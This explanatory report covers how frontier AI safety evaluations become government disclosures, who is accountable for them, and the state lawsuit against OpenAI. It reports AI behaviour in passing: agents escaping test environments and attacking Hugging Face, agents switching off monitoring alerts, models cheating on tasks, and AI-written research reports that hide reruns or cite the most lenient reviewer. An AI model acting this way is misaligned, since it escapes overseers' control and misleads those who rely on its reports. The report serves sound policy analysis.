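# Who reads AI safety evaluations in full, who signs disclosures to government, and who is accountable inside AI companies

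## From a safety evaluation to a government filing

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, whether it behaves in ways its developer did not intend, or whether its safeguards work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run most of these tests themselves. They test before releasing a model to customers, and often before letting their own staff rely on it. They then share some of their findings with governments and the public.

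Frontier AI safety laws cover companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations in California and 10²⁵ in the European Union. California reserves its stricter duties for "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use nearly the same computing and revenue thresholds as California.

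### What the tests look like

A dangerous-ability test measures how much a model could help someone who wants to do harm. In one common design, researchers recruit volunteers with no training in biology, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets in planning a laboratory procedure. Testers want a version of the model without its usual refusals, because a refusal reveals little about the model's abilities. Kodama and Chen note that the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, provides for such access where security allows. The Code also recommends at least twenty business days of testing before release.

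Behaviour tests examine what a model does when it is free to choose its actions. Testers might put a model in charge of a simulated company's servers, give it a goal, and give it access to a switch that turns off the software logging its actions. They then check whether the model used the switch and what it wrote in its reasoning just before.

In a safeguard test, testers take the version of the model that customers will get and try to extract help that it should refuse. They reword the request, put it in a story, or split it into harmless-looking pieces. They measure the protection by the share of attempts that succeed and the hours of skilled work each one took.

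A company can still sell a model that does alarmingly well on the biology test if the safeguard test shows that ordinary users cannot access that knowledge. The argument for release then depends entirely on the safeguard result, and a reader who sees only one result will misjudge the model.

Under the Code, companies run lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life, such as after a certain amount of training, and a full risk assessment before the model reaches the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). They should normally bring in independent outside evaluators for a new model as well. By release day, one model's results may be spread across dozens of files that different people wrote at different times.

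### The chain of documents

Companies differ in their job titles and in how formal they are, but the papers usually follow the same order.

| Document | Who typically writes it | Who typically receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts and scores | Testing software, under the engineers who run it | The testing team |
| Testing team's report | The researchers who designed and ran the test | Safety managers and risk staff |
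| Internal risk assessment | Risk or safety staff, drawing on many test reports | The executives who decide on release |
| Release decision | A senior executive or a committee | Product, security and safety teams |
| System card | Safety researchers, with legal and communications staff | The public |
| Confidential filing | Legal and policy staff, with material from the safety team | A government agency |

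To follow a result from evaluation to filing, suppose a team has a new model try to break into a practice computer network 200 times, and it succeeds 14 times. The raw record is a score of 7 per cent and 200 transcripts, each containing every command the model typed and any reasoning it wrote down.

The testing team writes this up in a report of a few pages, which gives the success rate, describes the practice network, compares the model with its predecessor and sets out the team's doubts. Nearly every such report includes the doubt that the model might have done better with better tools, clearer instructions or more time, a problem evaluators call under-elicitation. The 7 per cent success rate is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how far the model's real ability exceeds it.

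Risk staff then use the company's safety framework to decide what the figure means. The framework is the company's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether it may use or release a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the term "frontier AI framework", defined as technical and organisational protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. In practice, a framework sets thresholds in advance. For example, it might require certain protections to be in place before anyone outside the company gets access to a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help.

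The Code calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one their models have not yet reached, and to set a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for the possibility that users may get around safeguards. But someone still has to judge whether 14 break-ins on a practice network fall short of breaking into "a well-defended network", and two competent people could read the transcripts and disagree. The internal risk assessment records the company's judgment and the reasons for it.

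On that basis, an executive or a committee decides whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back for more work. Signatories of the Code have committed to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must restrict the model, strengthen its protections or withdraw it, and then assess it again. The written record of the decision may be short, perhaps a memo or the minutes of a meeting, but it matters later because it shows what information the decision-makers had when they approved the release.

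The system card, published with the model, is the public report on the model's abilities, the tests and the safeguards. In the invented case, it might give the practice network one sentence and a bar in a chart. Developers started publishing system cards by choice. Now, under the Illinois act and New York's RAISE Act, as it stands in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a company can also meet its duty to publish a transparency report on a new model by putting the required information in its system card.

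Confidential filings differ in form and in how much a company must reveal, depending on the rule. Before releasing a model, signatories of the Code give the EU a Model Report, which is fuller than the system card and covers how the company identified, analysed and reduced the model's risks. The American states require large developers to send them a summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal use*, which means the company's own use of its models, for example to write software or do research. A model used this way may never go on sale, so there may be no system card to compare the summary with. California's legislators at first intended these assessments to be public, but according to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly, they then removed them from the public disclosure requirements and required confidential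 summaries instead.

Developers report incidents separately and much faster. They have 72 hours under the New York and Illinois laws and 15 days under California's, or 24 hours in all three states if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports cover real failures, and all three states' definitions of an incident exclude cases where a model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception. A disturbing result from a behaviour test will therefore normally reach a state government, if at all, through the slower summaries or the system card.

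### Who receives the filings

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the safety frameworks and Model Reports of companies that signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026. Meta did not sign the Code and has to show by other means that it complies with those rules.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is the state's disaster agency. Its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which leads to a secure reporting portal, lists the two kinds of filings the office accepts: reports of critical safety incidents and the periodic summaries on internal use. The act, also known as SB 53, dates from September 2025.

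New York has given the job to a new office within its Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In Illinois, developers send incident reports to both the attorney general and the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency. The summaries on internal use go to the agency. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as the first in any state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, and developers must send both offices a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

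The main federal recipient has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department. Companies take part voluntarily and hand over a model as well as paperwork. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers supplied versions with weakened safeguards for testing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the unit since 2024.

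On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Developers who take part let the government use the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, though it kept testing internally. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell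 what a company must do for the federal testers once it has agreed to take part.

These bodies are an odd mix of a disaster agency, a banking regulator, a state prosecutor and an intelligence service. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a reporting system before any of the state laws existed. It argued that a government recipient needs the security to protect sensitive information, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to act on it, and independence. It also suggested that different agencies might suit different kinds of information. A disaster agency and a financial regulator have long experience handling emergencies and confidential files, but they will mostly have to build the competence to judge a test of a model's hacking skills.

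That gap in competence makes the company's own account more important. Federal testers with access to a model can rerun the practice-network test and see whether they also get 14 break-ins, but an official in Sacramento has only a quarterly summary. The summary's value depends on whether the people who wrote it had the facts, and on whether anyone at the company would face consequences for getting them wrong.

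### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use these words loosely, but much of the argument about AI disclosures depends on distinguishing them. In the invented case, an engineer runs the practice-network test, and a company officer vouches for the report sent to the state. The report turns out to be misleading, and the company pays a fine.

The engineer had *responsibility*, the duty to do a task, and may have done it perfectly. The officer had *accountability*, the duty to explain and answer for how the work was done, with consequences if it was done badly. A board can impose those consequences without a court. It can ask the officer why 14 break-ins were reported as "no significant capability" and cut the officer's bonus or end their career over the answer. The company had *liability*, exposure to legal penalties or damages.

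The state laws put the liability on the company. In California, a large developer that fails to file a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois has the same maximum for a first violation and a $3 million maximum for later ones, and only its attorney general can bring the case. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 per cent of $500 million, the yearly revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

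From January 2027, a large developer that operates in New York must file a disclosure statement that names three contacts. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the first contact "shall be responsible for receiving inquiries". Illinois has copied the clause. The contact must take inquiries from the regulator, but the clause does not make that person accountable for whether the company's summaries are true. Rules differ on whether anyone must sign for the truth of those summaries.

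So the filing can mislead even if everyone along the chain does their own task. The engineer logged the break-ins, the risk staff made a defensible call, the lawyers shortened a paragraph, and the contact picked up the phone. Who at the company read everything, from the transcripts to the filing? Who signs what goes to the government? Who is accountable if the company's disclosure differs from its findings?

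## The gap between what was found and what is disclosed

In the practice-network case, the company's files recorded 14 break-ins and the testers' doubts about them, while the public got one sentence and a bar in a chart. The *disclosure gap* is the difference between what a company's evaluations found and what it tells a government or the public. Every developer has one, and some of the material in the files would be useless to outsiders or dangerous if misused. But the gap can also include a result that would have changed a regulator's mind.

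### How findings go missing

Much of the gap comes from ordinary summarizing. Sixty evaluations can produce thousands of transcripts, but an official needs a few pages, so the writer has to choose what to keep. Even a careful writer will lose some of the testers' doubts.

When a company *redacts* a passage, it leaves a mark, so readers know something is missing and can ask for it. If the company *omits* something instead, for example by describing only 58 of the 60 evaluations it ran, nobody outside the company can tell that there were two more.

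*Favourable framing* can mislead without omitting any facts. If a model broke into the practice network in 14 of 200 attempts, a company could instead report that the model failed in 93 per cent of them. The failure rate sounds much safer, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 7 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break-in in ten attempts is 52 per cent.

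A filing that was accurate when submitted can also be wrong a month later if users discover a new way around the safeguards or testers repeat an old evaluation with better tools. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, warns that the information behind a serious incident is often scattered, and that some of it may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident. The Code therefore calls for companies to keep track of this information before an incident occurs.

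Some of this withholding is legitimate. If a model told a volunteer which step in growing a pathogen usually fails and how to fix it, the company should publish that the model helped but withhold those details. It should also withhold the wording that got past a safeguard, at least until engineers have fixed the weakness. Trade secrets are a harder case. A company has a fair claim to keep its training methods from competitors, but they would learn little about those methods from the number of break-ins. They could still use that number to judge how capable an unreleased model is, so the company may reasonably withhold it until launch.

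A company can use any of these reasons to justify withholding details of how a model did something dangerous, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding that the model could do it.

The reasons for withholding hazardous details are weaker when the reader is a government than when it is the public. California exempts both incident reports and the summaries on internal use from its public records law, and Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. EU confidentiality rules cover what the AI Office receives. Agencies do get hacked, so officials might do better to view the most hazardous details in a secure room than to keep copies, but that risk doesn't justify a company never showing them the details.

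### What the EU and California require

Measures 7.3 to 7.7 of the Code set out most of what a Model Report must contain and when the AI Office must get it. A company that signed the Code must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, meaning the large-scale harms that the AI Act's rules for the most capable models address. It must also explain how it ran and scored each evaluation and how its testers drew out the model's abilities, and attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation.

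Random selection stops a company from picking flattering transcripts, but five is a small sample. If the company drew five of the 200 practice-network transcripts at random, it would have a 69 per cent chance of drawing none of the 14 break-ins. The Code partly solves this by requiring companies to add any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and to supply more random samples if the AI Office asks for them.

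The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security law. It also gets unredacted access to the company's safety framework within five business days of the company confirming the framework. A company acting in good faith can deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days after release if it first sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead with the release. The company must update the report if something materially undermines those reasons, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

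California's SB 53 requires much less. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer's public transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps the developer took under its safety framework. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The act sets no minimum contents for the confidential summaries that go to Cal OES and does not require samples.

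When a company publishes a document under the act, it may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

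That safeguard covers only findings included in the document. The clause does not require a company to keep a result it left out, so a company that wanted to hide a finding would do better to omit it than to redact it.

### Sixty evaluations in three documents

An invented example shows how much depends on the document. A company runs 60 evaluations of a new model's hacking ability, and in 57 the model stays below the danger threshold in the company's safety framework.

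In two others, it also stays below the threshold at first, but crosses it after the testers prompt more forcefully, with detailed instructions and a reminder to check its work.

The last evaluation is invalid as a measure of the model's hacking skill because the model got its perfect score by looking up the solution online. Engineers had meant to seal the practice network off from the internet but left one connection open.

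The system card reads, "In standard testing, the model did not reach our threshold for dangerous hacking ability." This is true, but a member of the public would conclude that the company tested the model and found it safe enough, and would have no reason to suspect that two results suggested otherwise. The threshold is meant to guard against skilled attackers, who will prompt the model that forcefully even if, as the company could argue in its defense, most customers never will.

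Giving the numbers would help only a little, because "57 of 60 below the threshold" looks like a 95 per cent exam mark. A danger threshold concerns whether the model can do the dangerous thing at all, and two valid crossings may be enough to show that it can, however many other tests it fails.

The company's engineers already use this model to write software, so its hacking ability belongs in the California summary on internal use. In the summary, the company might report that it assessed the model's ability to attack computer systems and judged the risk from internal use to be low. The official at Cal OES would learn that conclusion and perhaps the number of tests. Without the list of 60 results, the official could not find the crossings unless the company mentioned them.

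The AI Office learns far more from the Model Report. The report includes both crossings, the prompting that produced them, and at least five samples from each relevant evaluation. If the company counts all 60 evaluations as relevant, it submits at least 300 samples. An expert at the AI Office can read the samples and disagree with the company about whether the stronger prompting was realistic.

| Finding | System card | California summary | EU Model Report |
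|---|---|---|---|
| 57 results below the threshold | One sentence, perhaps a chart | The company's conclusion | Each relevant result, with methods and samples |
| Two crossings under stronger prompting | Only if the company mentions them | Only if the company mentions them | Both, with the prompting used |
| One invalid test | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Depends on whether the company considers it relevant |

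The invalid test is the one most likely to be left out of all three. Testers are right to throw out the score, which would overstate the model's skill. But the model also found a way out of an environment that the company believed it had sealed, and used it without permission. That finding about the model's behaviour and the company's ability to contain it can go unreported because the test was designed to answer a different question.

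Even in the EU, a company could argue that a void result is not "relevant", though the argument is weak because the Code treats a model's tendencies as part of its risk and lists near misses among the grounds for reassessing a safety framework. But the AI Office can only learn of the leak if someone at the company first recognises it as a near miss.

Suppose the engineers close the connection and repeat the test three weeks after release, and this time the model crosses the threshold without cheating. The company must update its Model Report if the result materially undermines its case for release. In California, it could wait for the next quarterly summary or send a written update "as appropriate". SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company releases a new or substantially modified model, and this model has not changed, so the old sentence could stay in the system card for months.

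### Misleading statements and the good-faith exception

SB 53's filing rules require little, but the law also bars frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban covers statements outside official filings, so a blog post or an interview could break it.

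The act does not define "materially". In American securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a court could apply the same test with a reasonable regulator in place of the investor. Under that test, the two crossings are clearly material, because they bear on whether the model is dangerous by the company's own standard.

It is less clear whether the system card is misleading. Its reassurance would have been false without the words "in standard testing." A prosecutor would still call it a half-truth, because the company knew of two results that undercut it. The company would reply that careful readers would understand from those words exactly what the reassurance covered.

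The ban has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. It does not cover a careless statement that the company sincerely believed, or a plausible one made by someone who knew it was false.

Suppose the California summary states without qualification that no evaluation reached the threshold. The *signatory*, the person who signs a disclosure and so vouches for it, is the company's head of policy. She read the final draft but none of the underlying findings.

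She believed the draft, so she can probably show good faith. Whether she acted reasonably depends on what she did before she signed. If she asked the head of testing for every result above the threshold and received a false answer, a court could well decide that she did. If she asked nothing, and the crossings were on the first page of a report she could have opened, her sincerity would not help much. If she avoided the report so she could later say she hadn't known, even her good faith is doubtful.

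The ban applies to the developer, but the exception does not specify whose belief counts as the company's. The testers knew about both crossings. If a court treats their knowledge as the company's, the company will struggle to show that its statement was reasonable, whatever the head of policy believed. If the court considers only her belief, a company could protect itself by choosing a signatory who knows very little. That reading fits badly with the legislature's stated aim of getting the government "timely and accurate information", but the wording does not rule it out, and a company's lawyers would be sure to argue for it.

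### California v. OpenAI

The main current dispute about a disclosure gap also began with a failure to isolate a test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

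Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the lawsuit's claim that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face's platform over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI made the incident public on July 21. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

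California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on November 16, 2026. The state's claims below are allegations, and no court has ruled on any of them.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public. It alleges that OpenAI assured them it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to hold the models. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. By OpenAI's own account, the complaint adds, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

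The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. For example, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI allegedly failed to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If the state could prove that, OpenAI would struggle to defend any public claim that it had followed the framework.

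OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint, so the public had not been told about at least 53.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported the 80 incidents, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. OpenAI could also have good reason to stay quiet about an incident while the owner of an affected website fixes a weakness.

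Those reasons would justify a delay in telling the public, but they do less to explain OpenAI's response to the attorney general's office. The office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. If so, the state knows how many incidents there were but very little about most of them.

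SB 53's incident rules would not necessarily have required disclosure of the missing details. Under the act, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls is also reportable, but only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A company could lose control of its agents 80 times without having to file an incident report with Cal OES, if nobody was hurt and no other category applied.

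The complaint's title page cites the laws behind the suit's two main claims, which are the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. SB 53 is not one of them, but it could still matter to the case, because the state can argue that a business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaches another statute.

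Under the older law, California courts generally ask whether a business's statements were likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove intent. Arguing that an executive was sincere and had not read the findings would therefore be a weaker defence than it would be under SB 53.

The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up related profits and pay $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. The court might count differently, since misleading statements can reach millions of people, but the orders could easily matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

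OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He said it had also created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

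Anthropic and Meta have also said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This weakens the charge that OpenAI's testing was unusually reckless, but it does not explain the difference between 80 incidents and 27, or answer the charge that the company's assurances about its testing were misleading.

The suit may also discourage companies from disclosing more than they have to. NPR reports that California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. One of them, according to the Associated Press, was a report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A rival that had published less would have given the state less evidence, and its lawyers may now advise it to keep publishing less. Voluntary disclosure is risky for a company when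 its competitors can stay silent, which is one reason to specify in law what every company must disclose.

OpenAI gave the state a count, so somebody at the company must have compiled one. If the case proceeds, the state can ask whether the people who approved the public assurances had read the incident records behind that count, and when.

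## What it means to read the findings in full

If a prosecutor asks executives whether they read the incident records, someone who read a ten-page summary may feel entitled to say yes. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, writes that someone at each company in the federal testing scheme must read what its evaluations found "in full". That could mean reading:

- every transcript of every evaluation;
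- every finding, with the method behind it, the tests that failed or that the team threw out, and any dissent among staff;
- every finding in that sense, plus a random sample of transcripts.

### The reading load

Suppose a company runs 200 evaluations of a new model, each evaluation produces 100 transcripts, and a transcript averages five pages, for a total of 100,000 pages. Someone who reads 300 pages every day, which is fast for technical material, would need 333 days to read them all, while the federal government's voluntary testing window lasts up to 30 days.

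Five pages per transcript is probably too low an estimate for agents that work for hours. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the attack on Hugging Face. METR (2026), which published their report, describes over a thousand extremely long transcripts, and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. At 50 pages per transcript, the reader in the invented company would need nine years to finish.

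Twelve people could read the 100,000 pages in 28 days, but each would see only a twelfth of them. One might find a transcript in which the model got out of a sealed test environment, and another might find one in which it switched off logging. Either transcript could seem like a minor oddity on its own. Someone who knew about both would worry that the model can escape and hide its escape.

One person can read every finding. If each of the 200 evaluations has a five-page report, there are 1,000 pages to read. At 100 pages a day, which allows time to understand the methods, that takes ten days.

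A score can mean very little to a reader who doesn't know how it was measured. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. A company could accurately report "11.3 hours" to an official without the official learning that the model had cheated.

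The reader also needs the dissent, because people can agree on a conclusion and still disagree about something a regulator would want to know. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. The summary "An outside reviewer agreed that the risk was low" would be true but would omit this disagreement.

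METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data for that review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only the report can test its argument, but they can't easily tell whether the company left out a result. A reader inside the company should have at least as much access as METR had for the fuller review.

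Even a detailed finding is a summary, so the reader should also compare some findings with the raw record. Two random transcripts from each evaluation would add 400 transcripts, or 2,000 pages, about a week's reading at 300 pages a day. If none of the 400 shows the model tampering with its logs, the reader can be 95 per cent confident that it did so in fewer than about 0.75 per cent of all transcripts, which could still be almost 150 of the 20,000. A single alarming transcript would have only a 2 per cent chance of being in the sample, so the reader also needs every transcript that a tester flagged, much as the EU's Code adds informative transcripts to its random ones.

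Reading every finding and a sample therefore takes about 17 days, plus time for the flagged transcripts. This is the strictest standard one person can meet within a month, and it leaves some time for questions.

### How findings get lost between summaries

A reader who starts from the last summary depends on everyone who wrote an earlier one. If four people each summarise the previous person's document, and each keeps four out of five of the doubts in it, only 41 per cent of the original doubts reach the last summary.

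The wording also changes, from "the model did not break into the network with the tools we gave it" to "the model did not break into the network", and then to "the model cannot break into networks". The last claim is much broader, and nobody ran a test to support it.

Information can also be out of date by the time it reaches a regulator, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft's engines were larger than its predecessor's and made its nose pitch up in a sharp, high-speed turn. To correct this, Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically.

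As first designed, MCAS could activate only in that turn, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound, and an ordinary passenger flight would never make such a turn. In June 2015, Boeing employees described it that way to the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides how much training pilots need for a new aircraft. Boeing admitted these facts in a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice.

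Boeing then extended the function down to 0.2 times the speed of sound, which covered nearly all of the aircraft's speed range, including the speeds around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the FAA staff who judged the aircraft's airworthiness, but not the FAA's training group. The two groups had separate staff and reporting lines, and each got its information from a different Boeing team.

In August 2016, without knowing about the change, the training group provisionally chose "Level B" training, which pilots could complete on a tablet in a few hours. Boeing had wanted this result from the start, because training in a full flight simulator would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines.

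Three months later, Boeing's chief technical pilot, who led the team that informed the training group, noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, and the colleague replied that no one had told them. Boeing admitted that the two then deliberately concealed the change from the training group. Within days, the FAA sent Boeing a draft of its training report. The chief technical pilot asked colleagues to check it for "glaring issues" and proposed deleting a reference to MCAS. Boeing's admission does not prove he was guilty, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

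Even on the airworthiness side, only some of the people who needed to know about the changes to MCAS learned of them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the changes, which included greater power to lower the nose, according to AIN (2020), an aviation news service. FAA flight-test staff knew of the revision, but certification engineers told the inspector general that they had not known, Courthouse News reported. Several of those engineers first learned the full details of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash, The Columbian reports. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) concluded that Boeing's chief project engineer for the aircraft had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

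One person with the whole file could have caught the outdated description before August 2016. But from November, the people dealing with the training group knew the truth, and reading more would not have made them tell it. AI companies risk giving an outdated description whenever one team briefs an agency about a model that another team is still changing.

### Choosing the reader

Five people in a typical company could plausibly read the findings in full. Their strengths vary between firms but usually follow this pattern.

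| Candidate | Technical skill | Access to findings | Time | Independence | Knowledge of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation lead | High | Full | Little during testing | Low | Low |
| Safety officer | Fairly high | Full, if the company grants it | Enough, if this is a main duty | Moderate | Moderate |
| Compliance lawyer | Low | Often only drafts and summaries | Enough | Moderate | High |
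| Chief executive | Varies | Full on request | Very little | Low | Moderate, with advice |
| Outside board member | Usually low | Whatever managers provide | A few days a quarter | High | Varies |

The evaluation lead understands the tests best, but she chose the methods and would be reviewing her own work. If she wrongly assumed that a practice network was sealed, she will probably make the same assumption when she reads the report.

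A compliance lawyer knows when an omission could make a statement misleading, but may not see why a model that passed an evaluation crossed the threshold when the prompt was changed. Lawyers who work apart from the engineers may never hear of the change. In a later agreement with Boeing, the Department of Justice found that the company had breached the 2021 deal, partly by not sufficiently integrating its ethics and compliance programme with its safety and quality programmes.

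Few chief executives can spend 17 days on one model's files, and most have a strong interest in releasing the model. An outside board member has less to gain from the release, but depends on managers for the documents and may not know what to ask for.

The safety officer is the best choice for most companies, provided the job comes with enough time and access to the raw files. The lawyer and the officer should check the disclosure together, and the evaluation lead should answer questions without editing the officer's notes. For a subject like virology, the officer will need a specialist to judge the methods, and could ask that person to sign for that part.

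The safety officer's weak point is independence, especially if the chief executive sets the officer's bonus and wants to launch soon. A company can reduce this weakness by giving the board the officer's own notes, including the threshold crossings and the dissents in their original words. Directors would learn more from twenty pages of these notes than from a polished presentation of the same length.

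### Using AI to read and write

An AI model can read 100,000 pages far faster than any safety officer, so companies will be tempted to have a model read the transcripts and write the report.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found good reason for caution about the writing. It tested whether Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given 3,000 hours of processor time each, could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

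Their write-ups suggested much more success. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol left them out of its write-up. Both models also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye judged these descriptions were not directly untrue. A safety officer who read only the write-ups would have had little reason to suspect a problem, and the researchers had to check each result themselves.

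R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which agents spent up to six days on questions from unpublished papers. The original papers' authors reviewed the two AI-written papers and rejected both. One reviewer complained that the heavily hedged prose often obscured what the agents had done and found. The agents had also used several automated reviewers and cited the most lenient one in their final reports.

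A model may do better at summarising someone else's results, although the evidence is thin. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of AI summaries of clinical trials on a scale from one to three (fully faithful). The average was 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, 2.29 for factual accuracy and 2.71 for avoiding selective reporting. On those scores, a safety officer should worry more about unsupported claims than about selective reporting.

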